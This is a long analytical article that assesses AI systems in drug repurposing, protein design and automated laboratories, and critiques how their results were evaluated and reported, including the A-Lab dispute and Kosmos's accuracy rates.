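Suppose it takes 100 units of drug A alone, or 40 units of drug B alone, to kill half the cells. If 25 units of A combined with 10 units of B also kill half the cells, the index is 25/100 + 10/40 = 0.5. An index of 1 means the drugs' effects simply add up, below 1 means synergy, and above 1 means the drugs interfere with each other. The combinations were mostly synergistic in MOLM-13 cells but showed a mixture of synergy and interference in KG-1a cells.

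The team points out that a ranking system could help most with drug combinations, because there are too many to test them all. A list of 2,300 drugs contains about 2.6 million pairs. But the team did not test any random combinations alongside the seven, so it's unclear how often two randomly chosen cancer drugs would have done as well.

The researchers call the cell experiments a viability check and say that good results in cells do not guarantee that a drug will work in a patient. Each dose curve combines three independent experiments, all from the same project.

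### Two picks from a scientist, three from an AI system

Unlike the leukaemia work, a study of liver fibrosis compared the AI's choice of drug targets with a human expert's. Fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue that can lead to cirrhosis. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. The system suggested blocking three kinds of protein that control such changes: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. The Stanford geneticist Gary Peltz, one of the study's leaders, reviewed the literature and picked two other epigenomic targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

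The team grew liver organoids from human stem cells, engineered so that the cells producing collagen, the main material of scars, would glow. The signalling protein TGFβ makes these organoids scar, and the glow indicates how much. The researchers added each drug with the TGFβ and counted cells to identify drugs that reduced the glow only by killing cells.

Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that blocks HDACs, prevented the scarring, as did all three BRD4 inhibitors that the team tried. The DNMT1 inhibitor failed and was toxic to the cells. Two of the AI system's three suggestions therefore worked, but neither of the two chosen by the scientist, Peltz, reduced the scarring.

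This result is encouraging, but it rests on only five targets. If the two lists were equally good and exactly two of the five targets worked, both would be on Co-Scientist's list 30% of the time by chance, because three of the ten possible pairs of targets come entirely from that list.

The comparison was also a bit uneven. The team tested five compounds against Co-Scientist's three targets, but only one against each of Peltz's. If the EZH2 inhibitor was a poor choice for this organoid, the experiment could have missed a good target. The team tested three compounds against BRD4, though one would have been enough. Guan and colleagues describe Peltz's choices as "other" targets, so it is unclear whether he might have picked HDACs himself if they had not already been on the AI's list. Peltz is also only one liver specialist, and another might have done better or worse.

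Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) says that vorinostat "blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive liver scarring". This figure, the most quoted from the study, measures changes in DNA packaging, not scar tissue. TGFβ changed how the DNA was packaged around 636 genes, and with vorinostat the number of affected genes was 91% lower. A drug the team already knew to be anti-fibrotic, which blocks a protein called p38, lowered the number by 94%. The BRD4 inhibitor lowered it by only 43% and still blocked fibrosis, so the percentage is at best a loose guide to how well a drug prevents scars.

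Vorinostat had also been tested against fibrosis before. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered it as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they cite earlier experiments in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents. Google DeepMind counts it as a strength that the system found a drug that only a handful of papers had linked to the disease. That seems fair, because finding a neglected lead is useful, even if it is a smaller achievement than coming up with a new idea.

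Earlier studies had also supported Peltz's target, EZH2. Drugs that block it had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models, but the one he chose failed in the organoids. Either the mouse or the organoid results may be misleading about EZH2, and if the organoid results are, his choice might have been a good one. The organoids contain no immune cells, which the researchers acknowledge is a gap because immune cells play an important part in liver disease. The researchers also added each drug at the same time as the TGFβ, so the experiment shows that vorinostat can prevent scarring, but most patients would need treatment for scars they already have.

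### Robin and ripasudil

Robin's search for a treatment for dry macular degeneration turned up Y-27632 in the first round of testing and ripasudil in the second. Both are ROCK inhibitors, which block the enzyme rho kinase. The experiment compared cells given ripasudil with cells given only the solvent, so it shows that ripasudil had an effect. It did not test whether an eye specialist's list would have contained something better.

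It's hard to tell how many drugs failed because the number tested is unclear. The 2025 preprint describes five candidates in the first round, one of them a pair of compounds, and ten in the second. That makes 16 compounds, but its methods table lists 21. The announcement by Rodriques and colleagues gives ten candidates for the first round, which would fit the table. The number matters because the best of twenty candidates is somewhat more likely to have come out on top by chance than the best of fifteen.

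Ghareeb and colleagues report that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, but they tested each drug at the highest concentration proposed in the literature, which was 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. Ripasudil may well be the better drug, but the fivefold difference in dose could also explain the result. The team agrees that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer incubation.

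The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Robin's analysis gave a 7.5-fold effect and the human analysis gave 1.75-fold. The two analyses followed similar steps. The human one also subtracted background signal, but there was too little of it to explain the gap. A 1.75-fold effect would still be real, but it was measured in cells that had three hours to swallow fluorescent beads, while the disease develops over years.

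The most vigorous objection was that the idea was not new. Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that scientists pointed to earlier work proposing ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, looked for earlier proposals himself and thought anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. He found the tools interesting but doubted the claim that the system had fully automated discovery.

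Robin had plenty of published material to work with, and the drug class, the disease and the cell function already appeared close together in it. *The interplay of autophagy and oxidative stress*, a 2022 review of therapies for retinal degeneration, covers ripasudil's use in glaucoma and its protection of nerve fibres in rodents. *Thrombospondin 1 Mediates Autophagy Upon Inhibition of the Rho-Associated Protein Kinase Inhibitor*, a 2024 paper on blocking the enzyme that ripasudil blocks, opens with macular degeneration and the retinal cells that swallow debris.

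Robin's developers answer that the earlier proposals concerned the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow. To their knowledge, no one had proposed ROCK inhibitors' effect on how cells swallow material as a reason to use them for the dry form. The two forms diverge as they progress, so the difference is real, though narrow. Andrew White, one of the developers, took the complaint that the idea was obvious in retrospect as a compliment, because it meant that people believed it. The team also concedes that ripasudil is not comparable to "move 37", a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016.

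Since the preprint, according to Rodriques and colleagues, the *Nature* version of May 2026 has added tests in primary human retinal cells, which come from human tissue and represent the eye better than the standard laboratory line. It also reports a second mechanism, in which an experimental compound called KL001 makes the cells swallow more by acting on their daily rhythm. The team knows of no earlier proposal of this kind, so KL001 could be the more original finding, but it is further from clinical use because nobody has given it to a human. Ripasudil is already an approved eye drop, although getting enough of it to the retina, at the back of the eye, is a problem.

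### Proteins that bind

Protein design allows much larger tests than drug repurposing. Software can produce a new protein sequence in minutes, and a laboratory can make hundreds of these proteins at once and check whether each sticks to its target. A protein that sticks is called a binder.

The Virtual Lab, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, is a multi-agent system in which language models play a principal investigator, several specialists and a critic. Its task was to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind newer variants of the COVID-19 virus. According to a commentary on the project, *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, the agents started from four known nanobodies and built a pipeline of existing protein software to mutate them. The pipeline scored the mutants and selected 92 for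 laboratory testing. One of them, a version of the nanobody Nb21 with four mutations, gained binding to the variants JN.1 and KP.3. Another, a mutant of the nanobody Ty1, gained binding to JN.1.

Comparison with the unmutated nanobodies shows that the mutations made a difference. It can't show whether the agents chose mutations better than a graduate student would have with the same software, or how many random mutants would have worked. The commentary goes too far in describing the results as functional therapeutic molecules, because a nanobody that binds a virus does not necessarily stop it from infecting cells, let alone treat a patient.

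Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published a much larger test in August 2026. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave two Claude models the names of 16 target proteins. Claude chose where on each target a binder should attach, ran open-source design programs, and returned 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign. People chose the targets and wrote a 16,000-word prompt on how an expert runs such a project, but made no design decisions after that.

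The testing was much stricter than in the drug studies. Anthropic ordered every design Claude delivered, with the sequences shuffled, from two outside laboratories. Neither laboratory knew which model had produced a design or how Claude had ranked it, and neither saw the other's data. One target clumped together and gave no usable measurements. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound. The two laboratories' raw findings agreed for 89% of the designs both measured, which is the closest any of these projects comes to independent replication.

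Claude found binders for 14 of the 15 targets, but that count is a little generous. For one of the 14, only one of 30 designs bound, and for another, only three of 90 did, all weakly. The one failure was maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein for which none of the 90 designs worked. In contrast, 72 of 90 designs bound the immune receptor TREM2, so the average hit rate depends heavily on the choice of targets. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares Claude's results with a typical hit rate of 10–15%, but the comparison is rough because that rate comes from a public database covering other targets and methods.

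A better comparison comes from open competitions that Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories, had run on six of the same targets with the same assay.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus glycoprotein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
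| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Claude did clearly better on the first four targets, but the differences on the last two could easily be due to chance. For RBX1, Anthropic also had the winning competition entry remade and measured on the same plate as Claude's designs, and Claude's best design bound about eleven times more tightly than it did.

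These results are impressive, but the contest was uneven. The entrants included both amateurs and experts, and they had different budgets. Anthropic allowed $10,000 of computing for each single-target campaign. Claude's reading list also included reports or results from four of the six competitions, which the entrants could not have read while competing. Shanehsazzadeh notes these differences and the lack of a matched campaign by human experts, and therefore does not claim that Claude's designs beat what experts could achieve with the same tools. Anthropic's public summary is less careful, and describes Claude as performing as well as leading human experts "or even better".

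Multiple earlier design efforts had reported no binders for TNFα, an inflammation protein that several approved drugs target. Twelve of 150 new designs bound it. All twelve came from Claude Opus 4.8 and none from Mythos Preview, which did better overall. The twelve are variations on four basic structures, so they are closer to four successes than twelve. Each campaign ran only once, so the difference between the models could be luck.

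Anthropic tested every design, so the experiment also shows whether Claude ranked them well. Of the designs Claude ranked first for a target, 49% bound, compared with 28% of all designs in the same lists. Claude's order was better than a random one, but no better than ranking by the scores of specialist programs that predict how two proteins fit together, on which Claude had largely relied. Those scores also did little to predict the failures, as designs for maltose-binding protein scored nearly as well as designs for targets where many bound. Claude's main contribution was probably to run the whole project in a day or two, when this used to take a specialist days or weeks.

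Anthropic has since repeated the exercise with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model designed binders with very high affinity. Two external organisations again did the measurements. Neither test showed whether a binder does anything useful once it is attached. Anthropic describes a tight binder as just the first step towards a drug.

### What a fair test would need

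Anthropic showed that complete and blind reporting is possible. No one has yet properly compared an AI system's choices with people's choices from the same starting list. The leukaemia project would be a good place to do this because it already has a fixed list of 2,300 drugs and a simple assay.

The laboratory would need three groups of drugs: Co-Scientist's top-ranked candidates, drugs chosen by oncologists who had not seen that ranking, and drugs picked at random. A drug in more than one group would count for each. Before starting, the team would fix the doses and decide what counts as a success, including how much harm to the control cells is acceptable. Someone outside the team would label the tubes with codes so the people running and analysing the assay could not tell which group a drug came from. The team would publish the result for every drug.

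The random group provides the base rate. If 25% of randomly chosen drugs kill leukaemia cells at the tested dose, the assay is easy to pass and a 60% success rate is less impressive than it sounds. Comparison with the expert group shows whether the system adds anything to what a hospital already has.

Five drugs per group would be too few. Suppose that 10% of random drugs and 30% of Co-Scientist's drugs work. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the laboratory would need to test about 60 drugs per group. If 20% of the experts' drugs worked, distinguishing their success rate from Co-Scientist's would take about 290 drugs per group. Showing that an AI system beats good scientists therefore takes many more tests than showing that it beats random choice, unless it beats the scientists by a wide margin.

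The effect of human filtering needs to be tested separately. In the leukaemia study, oncologists cut 30 candidates to five, and the success of those five could reflect the system's judgement, the oncologists' judgement or both. Testing the other 25 would show how much the oncologists' selection contributed. If those 25 did equally well, the selection added little, but if most of them failed, the oncologists deserve a good share of the credit. Google designed Co-Scientist to work with scientists, so it is also legitimate to test the combination, but the fair comparison is then with oncologists choosing from an equally long list that didn't come from an AI system.

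The Co-Scientist team argues that large-scale experimental validation is too slow and expensive to be feasible. The objection is strong for organoids and stronger for animals, but it is weaker for cells in a dish, since the robot Eve screened 4,800 compounds in a single run more than ten years ago. A laboratory with a robot could test all 2,300 drugs and would hardly need a ranking. The ranking becomes valuable when each test is expensive or there are millions of combinations, but a fair test of the ranking is also hardest to afford in those cases.

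Expert opinion is a cheaper but imprecise substitute for laboratory tests. The Co-Scientist team asked biomedical experts to rank the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, while random ranking would average 2.5. The team says the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

An AI system that only matches human experts might still be worth using if it is faster. Many laboratories would be glad to have Co-Scientist's list if it did no better than the oncologists' list but took two days to produce instead of two months. A fair test should therefore record the time and money spent on each list. The published studies mostly omit this information for the human lists.

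### How far the most advanced drug has gone

Most drugs that show promise in cells never become treatments for the disease in question. Few therapies win approval even after a first animal study, and a drug that has worked only in cells is at an earlier stage than that. Repurposed drugs have an advantage because doctors already know a lot about their safety, but that knowledge applies to the usual dose and the usual patients. A new disease may require a higher dose in sicker patients.

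Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a progressive scarring of the lungs, is further along in development than any other AI-originated drug. Insilico used AI to help find the target and design a new molecule, but not the language-model agents behind the leukaemia and liver studies. In September 2026 Insilico announced that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that regulators usually require before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

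Rentosertib shows that a drug from an AI-led programme can get through the early stages of human testing. It can't show how often this happens, because it is famous for getting further than the others. Calculating a success rate would require counting all the AI-originated drugs that companies started on at around the same time, including those they dropped without announcing it.

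## How far can AI run the laboratory work itself?

People did the laboratory work in the leukaemia, liver and eye studies. Handing that work to machines as well is hard, because an instruction that a technician understands at once leaves out most of what a robot needs. For example, "Incubate the samples at 39 degrees" doesn't specify which instrument to use, how to move the tubes there or whether to close the lids.

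Agents can now fill in many of these details. One of the most complete examples is AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University whose results appeared in *Nature* in November 2026. It can operate more than 20 types of equipment, and robotic arms carry samples between them. The 2025 preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues), describes how a typed request becomes a finished experiment.

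### From a sentence to a moving robot

In one test, the team asked AutoDNA to check eight samples for a DNA sequence, using a method that copies the sequence many times at a constant temperature. A sample that contains the sequence glows more brightly as the copies build up. The team told AutoDNA to measure the glow every five minutes and to count any sample above 3,000 units as positive.

A planning agent turned the request into a protocol for mixing the reagents, incubating them and measuring the glow. The method is simple enough that the agent didn't need to look anything up. For harder methods, a second agent searches the literature and a third checks which reagents are in stock.

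A programming agent then translated the protocol into machine code. It worked from commands it had extracted from the instruments' documentation, which Wu and colleagues call "atomic services", each with an explanation in ordinary language. The thermal cycler, which heats and cools tubes, has two, one to set the temperature and one to start. The agent wrote working code when it had these commands, but only an outline that no instrument could run when it didn't. In the working code, the pipette transfers the liquids, and the arm carries the tubes to the thermal cycler, which holds them at 39 degrees, and then to the fluorometer, which measures the glow.

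The agent also added a command to close the lids, which the protocol had not mentioned, so that the samples would not evaporate. But the first version of its code left out a transfer of reagents. The machines would have heated and measured empty wells, probably producing eight negative tests that looked normal. The agent found the omission when it checked its code against the instrument descriptions.

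Another agent ran the corrected code and collected the readings. AutoDNA reported five of the eight samples as positive, and a manual run of the same samples gave the same results.

Things can also go wrong during a run. When three users submitted different experiments at once, one program tried to move its tubes to a heater that was already in use. AutoDNA paused the program, rewrote it to use a thermal cycler instead and carried on. Such conflicts are easy to detect because the scheduling software tracks which instruments are busy. Recovering from an experiment that runs smoothly but gives a bad result is much harder. When AutoDNA built strands of DNA one letter at a time, its most common error was to leave a letter out. Wu and colleagues suspect that the magnetic beads used in the process were clumping, and they hope to fix this.

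Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, report a harder kind of recovery. Their system, ProtoPilot, was assembling DNA from short pieces when two steps failed: copying the carrier DNA and getting the product into bacteria. ProtoPilot used the results to revise the protocol, and sequencing confirmed that later attempts made the right products. This is encouraging, but it is a single case.

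### A week to save a sentence

AutoDNA can also improve a procedure over several rounds. The team asked it to build DNA with the highest yield per letter and, as a second priority, in the shortest time. The agents found two washing solutions, tested both and kept the better one. They then added a detergent and raised the concentrations of a cobalt salt, the enzyme and the DNA building blocks. The yield rose from 93% to 98% per letter. When they shortened the reaction, the yield fell slightly, so they stopped.

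Those few percentage points matter because the losses compound with each letter. At 93% per letter, only 56% of eight-letter strands (0.93^8) would be complete. At 97.7%, the average the team measured for the final procedure, 83% would be complete.

In Bayesian optimisation, people usually list the settings that a robot may vary, but here the agents came up with the list. However, they could draw on published literature about the reaction, and the final yield was comparable to what human chemists had already achieved.

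Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), which summarises the *Nature* paper, reports that AutoDNA ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster. The preprint's figures suggest that the gain depends heavily on how similar the experiments are. AutoDNA ran several versions of the DNA synthesis together in 399 minutes instead of 1,435, which is 3.6 times faster, partly because a multi-channel pipette can fill several tubes in one movement. The three users' unrelated experiments took 304 minutes instead of 473, which is 1.6 times faster. Both comparisons are with the same experiments run one after another, so they don't measure AutoDNA's speed against that of a laboratory staffed by people.

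In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored the 46-character sentence "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change" in DNA and read it back. It spread the sentence over 78 strands of eight letters each. In every strand, four letters gave the strand's position in the message, three held data and one helped to correct errors. The agents designed the code, built the strands, stored them, sequenced them and decoded the result. In the preprint, this took 162.9 hours and 9,365 machine steps. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) gives 11,382 operations for the *Nature* version, again with no errors in the recovered data.

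Saving one sentence took nearly a week, which is very slow, but the aim was to show that the system could coordinate a long chain of instruments. 中村 notes that people still restocked reagents and maintained the machines, and that the result covers particular experiments on equipment that people had set up for them. Success was also unusually easy to check, because the team could compare the sentence that came out with the one that went in. In most experiments, nobody knows the answer beforehand.

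### GPT-5 and the price of protein

A more commercial project used OpenAI's GPT-5 and the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, to try to make a protein cheaply. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses a mixture of DNA, the contents of burst bacteria and other ingredients instead of living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, February 2026) describes six rounds of experiments on a protein that glows green.

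In each round, GPT-5 designed plates of tiny reactions, with 78 recipes per plate and four copies of each recipe. The robots mixed them and measured the glow, which shows how much protein each recipe made. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote a notebook entry and designed the next round. In six months the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes this way. With the best one, the ingredients for a gram of protein cost $422, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory at Stanford University held that record, called the new result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

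It is hard to say how much of the saving is due to GPT-5. A large improvement came in the fourth round, when people changed several things at once. They gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the Stanford paper describing the previous record, and supplied better DNA and a better bacterial extract. But GPT-5 had suggested several ingredients critical to the Stanford recipe, including ribose, before anyone showed it the paper. A conventional optimiser with the same robots and ingredients would have been an informative comparison.

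The $698 comes from Stanford's published figures, not a side-by-side test, so differences in technique between the two laboratories could explain part of the gap. The recipe also may not suit other proteins. When the team tried one of its top recipes on twelve other proteins, only six showed up clearly on a standard gel.

The first round of measurements was very noisy, with copies of the same recipe often differing by more than 40%. GPT-5 criticised this in its notebook entries. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some so that the dispenser could handle them accurately and changed others that were forming solids. The typical variation then fell to 17%. Xu and colleagues distinguish between the conditions that software commands, the conditions that the machines produce and what the instruments measure. If GPT-5 specifies a certain amount of magnesium and the dispenser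 delivers half of it, the data will make a good recipe look bad, and GPT-5 will avoid that recipe in the next round of designs.

The loop also optimised reactions in plates, which were similar but not identical to the final test. The headline cost comes from reactions in 2-millilitre tubes, which people tested by hand. Tubes generally give much higher yields than the small wells of a plate, probably because more oxygen gets in. The winning recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the plates that the robots used for screening, the lowest plate yield of the six finalists. The team sensibly addressed this by retesting a varied set of good plate recipes in tubes.

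### Choosing among 1,933 hypotheses

The Chalmers yeast laboratory tested hypotheses rather than recipes. Its software generated 1,933, and the researchers selected ones that involved just five of the 16 amino acids. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes the results. Arginine made caffeine more harmful to yeast than their separate effects would predict. Glutamate made the cells more sensitive to a chemical called spermine, but glutamate did not build up inside them as the hypothesis required, so something else was probably responsible. Measuring only growth would have shown this effect but not the problem with the explanation.

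Contrary to the prediction, glutamate did not protect yeast from formic acid, but the software used the data from that experiment to pick another compound, aminoadipate. In tests, each millimolar of aminoadipate improved growth under formic acid by about 7%. The researchers say nobody had shown this protection before. The process was not fully automated, because people moved plates from one workstation to the next.

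### Checks before the robot moves

A mistake in a robot's instructions can waste a day and a plate of expensive reagents. AutoLabs, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, has several checks to catch such mistakes beforehand. It converts a written description into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses and mixes chemicals. According to PNNL (2026), a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks designing one experiment for this machine.

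In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) tested 20 configurations of the system on five experiments, running each configuration ten times. The simplest was a set of eight calibration samples, and the hardest involved timed reactions with vials moving between two plates. An expert wrote a reference procedure for each experiment. The agents ran on GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old models, so the error rates are probably out of date, but the types of error are still instructive.

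Some checks concern stoichiometry, the arithmetic of how much of each chemical to use. One agent can call four small programs that do these calculations with molecular weights from a public database. The results can still be wrong if the agent enters the wrong input. In one experiment, it entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", so the program used the wrong concentration.

The models without step-by-step reasoning made a similar mistake that the tools did not cause. One experiment used a 1% solution of ethylene carbonate, and these models treated it as pure. A 500-microlitre sample containing 0.4% ethylene carbonate needs 200 microlitres of the solution. With the models' mistake, the robot would add only 2, leaving the sample a hundred times too weak. Reasoning models mostly got this right, and choosing them reduced errors in chemical amounts more than any other change to the system.

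AutoLabs then reviews its own procedure. In a guided review, it works through a checklist, such as whether the vials are the right size and whether each chemical has its own step. In an unguided review, it looks for any mistake and can revise the procedure up to five times. A laboratory would probably want both, since the guided review was better at getting the steps right, while the unguided review was better at correcting amounts but often introduced unnecessary additions of water.

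The robot's hardware limits are a weaker safeguard because AutoLabs receives them as ordinary text in its instructions, which Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge doesn't guarantee compliance. Conventional code later converts the finished steps into the robot's file format, which prevents formatting errors but doesn't prevent a bad plan.

Ginkgo used a stricter method, in which software rejected any GPT-5 design that broke fixed rules about volumes, ingredients or plate layout. So many designs failed that the team had to request twice as many as it needed. The team found serious flaws in only two of the 480 plates it ran. On one, GPT-5 had overridden the required volume of buffer to make room for more ingredients, and the wells held too much liquid. The team then added a rule to prevent a repeat. On the other plate, GPT-5 had converted nanolitres to microlitres incorrectly, so each well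 contained only glucose and ribose. Fixed rules like these are very reliable, but only against errors that someone has anticipated.

A protocol can look plausible and still fail when checked. Jiang and colleagues tested code from 13 systems for correct syntax, match to the protocol and compatibility with the robot. General-purpose language models scored 77 to 86 out of 100 for code quality, but at most 35% of their code passed all the tests. ProtoPilot was designed for this task, and 96.6% of its code passed. A robot could run the code that passed, but the experiment may still fail for biological reasons.

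A person makes the last check in AutoLabs, reviewing the procedure before it runs. Panapitiya and colleagues asked an experienced engineer to work with the system and correct its mistakes. The results improved considerably, but the engineer still missed stirring commands that AutoLabs had left out, caps it had assigned to the wrong plate and an extra delay that, as R&D World reports, disabled a timed experiment. A chemist checking whether the right chemicals are going into the right vials can easily overlook such details. Only one expert took part, so the test can't show how typical this is. Three data scientists with little knowledge of chemistry also tried the system. On the simpler experiments, their answers to its questions made the procedures worse than when it was told only to use its best judgement.

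The physical robot fully executed two of the five experiments, according to R&D World. The instruction files loaded successfully for four of the five, with occasional problems for the timed one, but loading is only the first step in showing that an experiment works.

### What people still did

All four projects left people with important work, though of very different kinds.

| System | What the software and robots did | What people decided or did |
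|---|---|---|
| AutoDNA | Planned experiments, wrote code, scheduled instruments, ran and analysed the tests | Wrote the request and, where needed, the standard for success; restocked reagents; serviced equipment |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo | Designed recipes, mixed and measured them, analysed results, suggested new ingredients | Chose the protein and the goal; wrote all the robots' protocols; prepared and loaded materials; fixed stock solutions; bought new ingredients; improved the DNA and extract; retested the best recipes in tubes |
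| Chalmers yeast laboratory | Generated hypotheses, planned tests, grew and sampled yeast, analysed results | Set the scope; chose five amino acids; checked safety; moved plates; restocked supplies |
| AutoLabs | Turned a description into a procedure and a robot file | Chose and described the experiment; answered questions; selected hardware options such as pipette tips; reviewed the procedure |

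The manual jobs look temporary. A better conveyor could move the plates at Chalmers, as a track already does at Ginkgo. The human role in choosing the goal and deciding what counts as success looks less temporary. Two of Ginkgo's founders stress in WKNO's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026) that people must still supply the right questions and constraints. Ginkgo also kept GPT-5 away from the robots' protocols so that it would work on the biology and not on debugging. A team could presumably hand over the protocols too, as AutoDNA's did.

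### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known dispute about a self-driving laboratory concerns a measurement. It involves the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which belongs to the University of California and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and makes inorganic materials by mixing and heating powders. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days.

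The targets came from computer calculations of which compounds should be stable. Software trained on published recipes chose the starting powders and the temperature, and robots mixed and heated them. The laboratory then fired X-rays at each product. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, producing a pattern of peaks that helps identify it. Software used this pattern to estimate how much of the powder was the target compound. If it was more than half, the attempt counted as a success. Otherwise the system could try another recipe.

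A group including the chemists Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and Robert Palgrave of University College London re-examined the patterns and concluded, in a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automated reading of the patterns was unreliable, that some of its fits were poor, and that the predictions had overlooked disorder. For a compound containing two metals, the calculation might predict a crystal in which each metal occupies its own regular positions, while in the real powder the metals are mixed at random over the same positions. The disordered version may be a material that chemists have known for decades. The group thought this was likely for two-thirds of the claimed successes.

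This mistake is easy to make because the two versions can have nearly the same pattern. The ordered crystal has extra peaks, but they may be too weak to distinguish from the background. Software that tests only the ordered version can fit it to the main peaks and report success. The robot Adam had a similar weakness with its yeast gene because its model did not include the rival explanation.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied that a person could analyse the patterns better, but that the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a reasonable defence of the robots, which had mixed and heated the powders for 17 days with little help. It doesn't support the claim that the compounds were new, because an autonomous laboratory that can't tell a new compound from a known one has not yet achieved discovery. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps.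 Can the science keep up?* reports that *Nature* has since corrected the paper.

A closed loop is only as reliable as the measurement used to detect success, and it can compound that measurement's errors. Suppose the X-ray software wrongly reports success for 5% of failed recipes, and the laboratory tries up to five recipes for each target. If the errors are independent, a compound that is impossible to make has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of being listed as a discovery, because the loop keeps trying after a reported failure but stops after a reported success.

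The A-Lab's problem was probably worse than this, because its software would be likely to mistake a disordered crystal for an ordered one every time it analyzed that powder. Repeating the experiment would therefore not help. Neither would checking which elements the powder contains, because the ordered and disordered versions can contain the same elements in the same proportions. A slower, more detailed X-ray scan might reveal whether the weak extra peaks are there, but someone would have to know to look for them.

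## How often are the reported findings correct?

Each of the A-Lab's claims was that a powder contained a new compound, and chemists could check this against the X-ray patterns. A system that analyses data and writes reports can make dozens of different claims in one run, so checking them takes much longer. The developers of Kosmos, Edison Scientific's data-analysis system, asked experts to check a sample of its claims.

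### The developers' test of Kosmos

Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to judge the accuracy of 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The scientists found 79.4% of them accurate, but the figure varied a lot by type of statement.

| Type of statement | How the expert checked it | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the same dataset with their own code | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
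| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation | Judged whether it followed from the rest of the report | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

The developers chose the three reports themselves and call them representative. The experts could not see Kosmos's code or citations, so they had to reach each result on their own, which makes the test stricter. But when bad wording left an expert unsure about a statement, the developers clarified it and asked again, which may have raised the score a little.

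Some errors were simple. In the study of cooled mice, Kosmos reported a very strong negative correlation between a type of fat and a protective chemical. The expert found that Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some mice, and that the real correlation was not significant. Other errors were matters of judgement. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane fat in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the mice kept warm. Kosmos took this as evidence that the brain remodels its membranes to cope with cold. The expert doubted that such a small difference meant anything, especially as the percentage in untreated mice fell between the two.

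Most readers will remember the interpretations, which were right little more than half the time. There were only 19, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. The experts also had to assume that the context for each interpretation was correct, so if an interpretation rests on one data analysis, the chance that the analysis is right and the inference is reasonable is about 50% (0.855 × 0.579).

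In their announcement of Kosmos, two of its developers, Rodriques and Hinks (2025), wrote that 79.4% of its "conclusions" are accurate. "Conclusions" is a generous term, because more than half of the statements were results of individual analyses. The developers acknowledge later in the announcement that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant.

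### How errors add up

If a conclusion depends on five statements, each with a 79.4% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, there is only a 32% chance that all five are right (0.794^5). At the same accuracy, an average of about five of the roughly 25 claims in a typical Kosmos discovery would be wrong, though the main conclusion may not depend on all 25.

The errors are probably not independent. If Kosmos mixes up the values for some mice, every statement that uses those values may be wrong. Errors then cluster in some conclusions, so the chance that all five statements are correct is higher than 32%. If the five were always either all correct or all wrong, it would be 79.4%. But when errors cluster, five statements can also appear to confirm one another because they all contain the same mistake.

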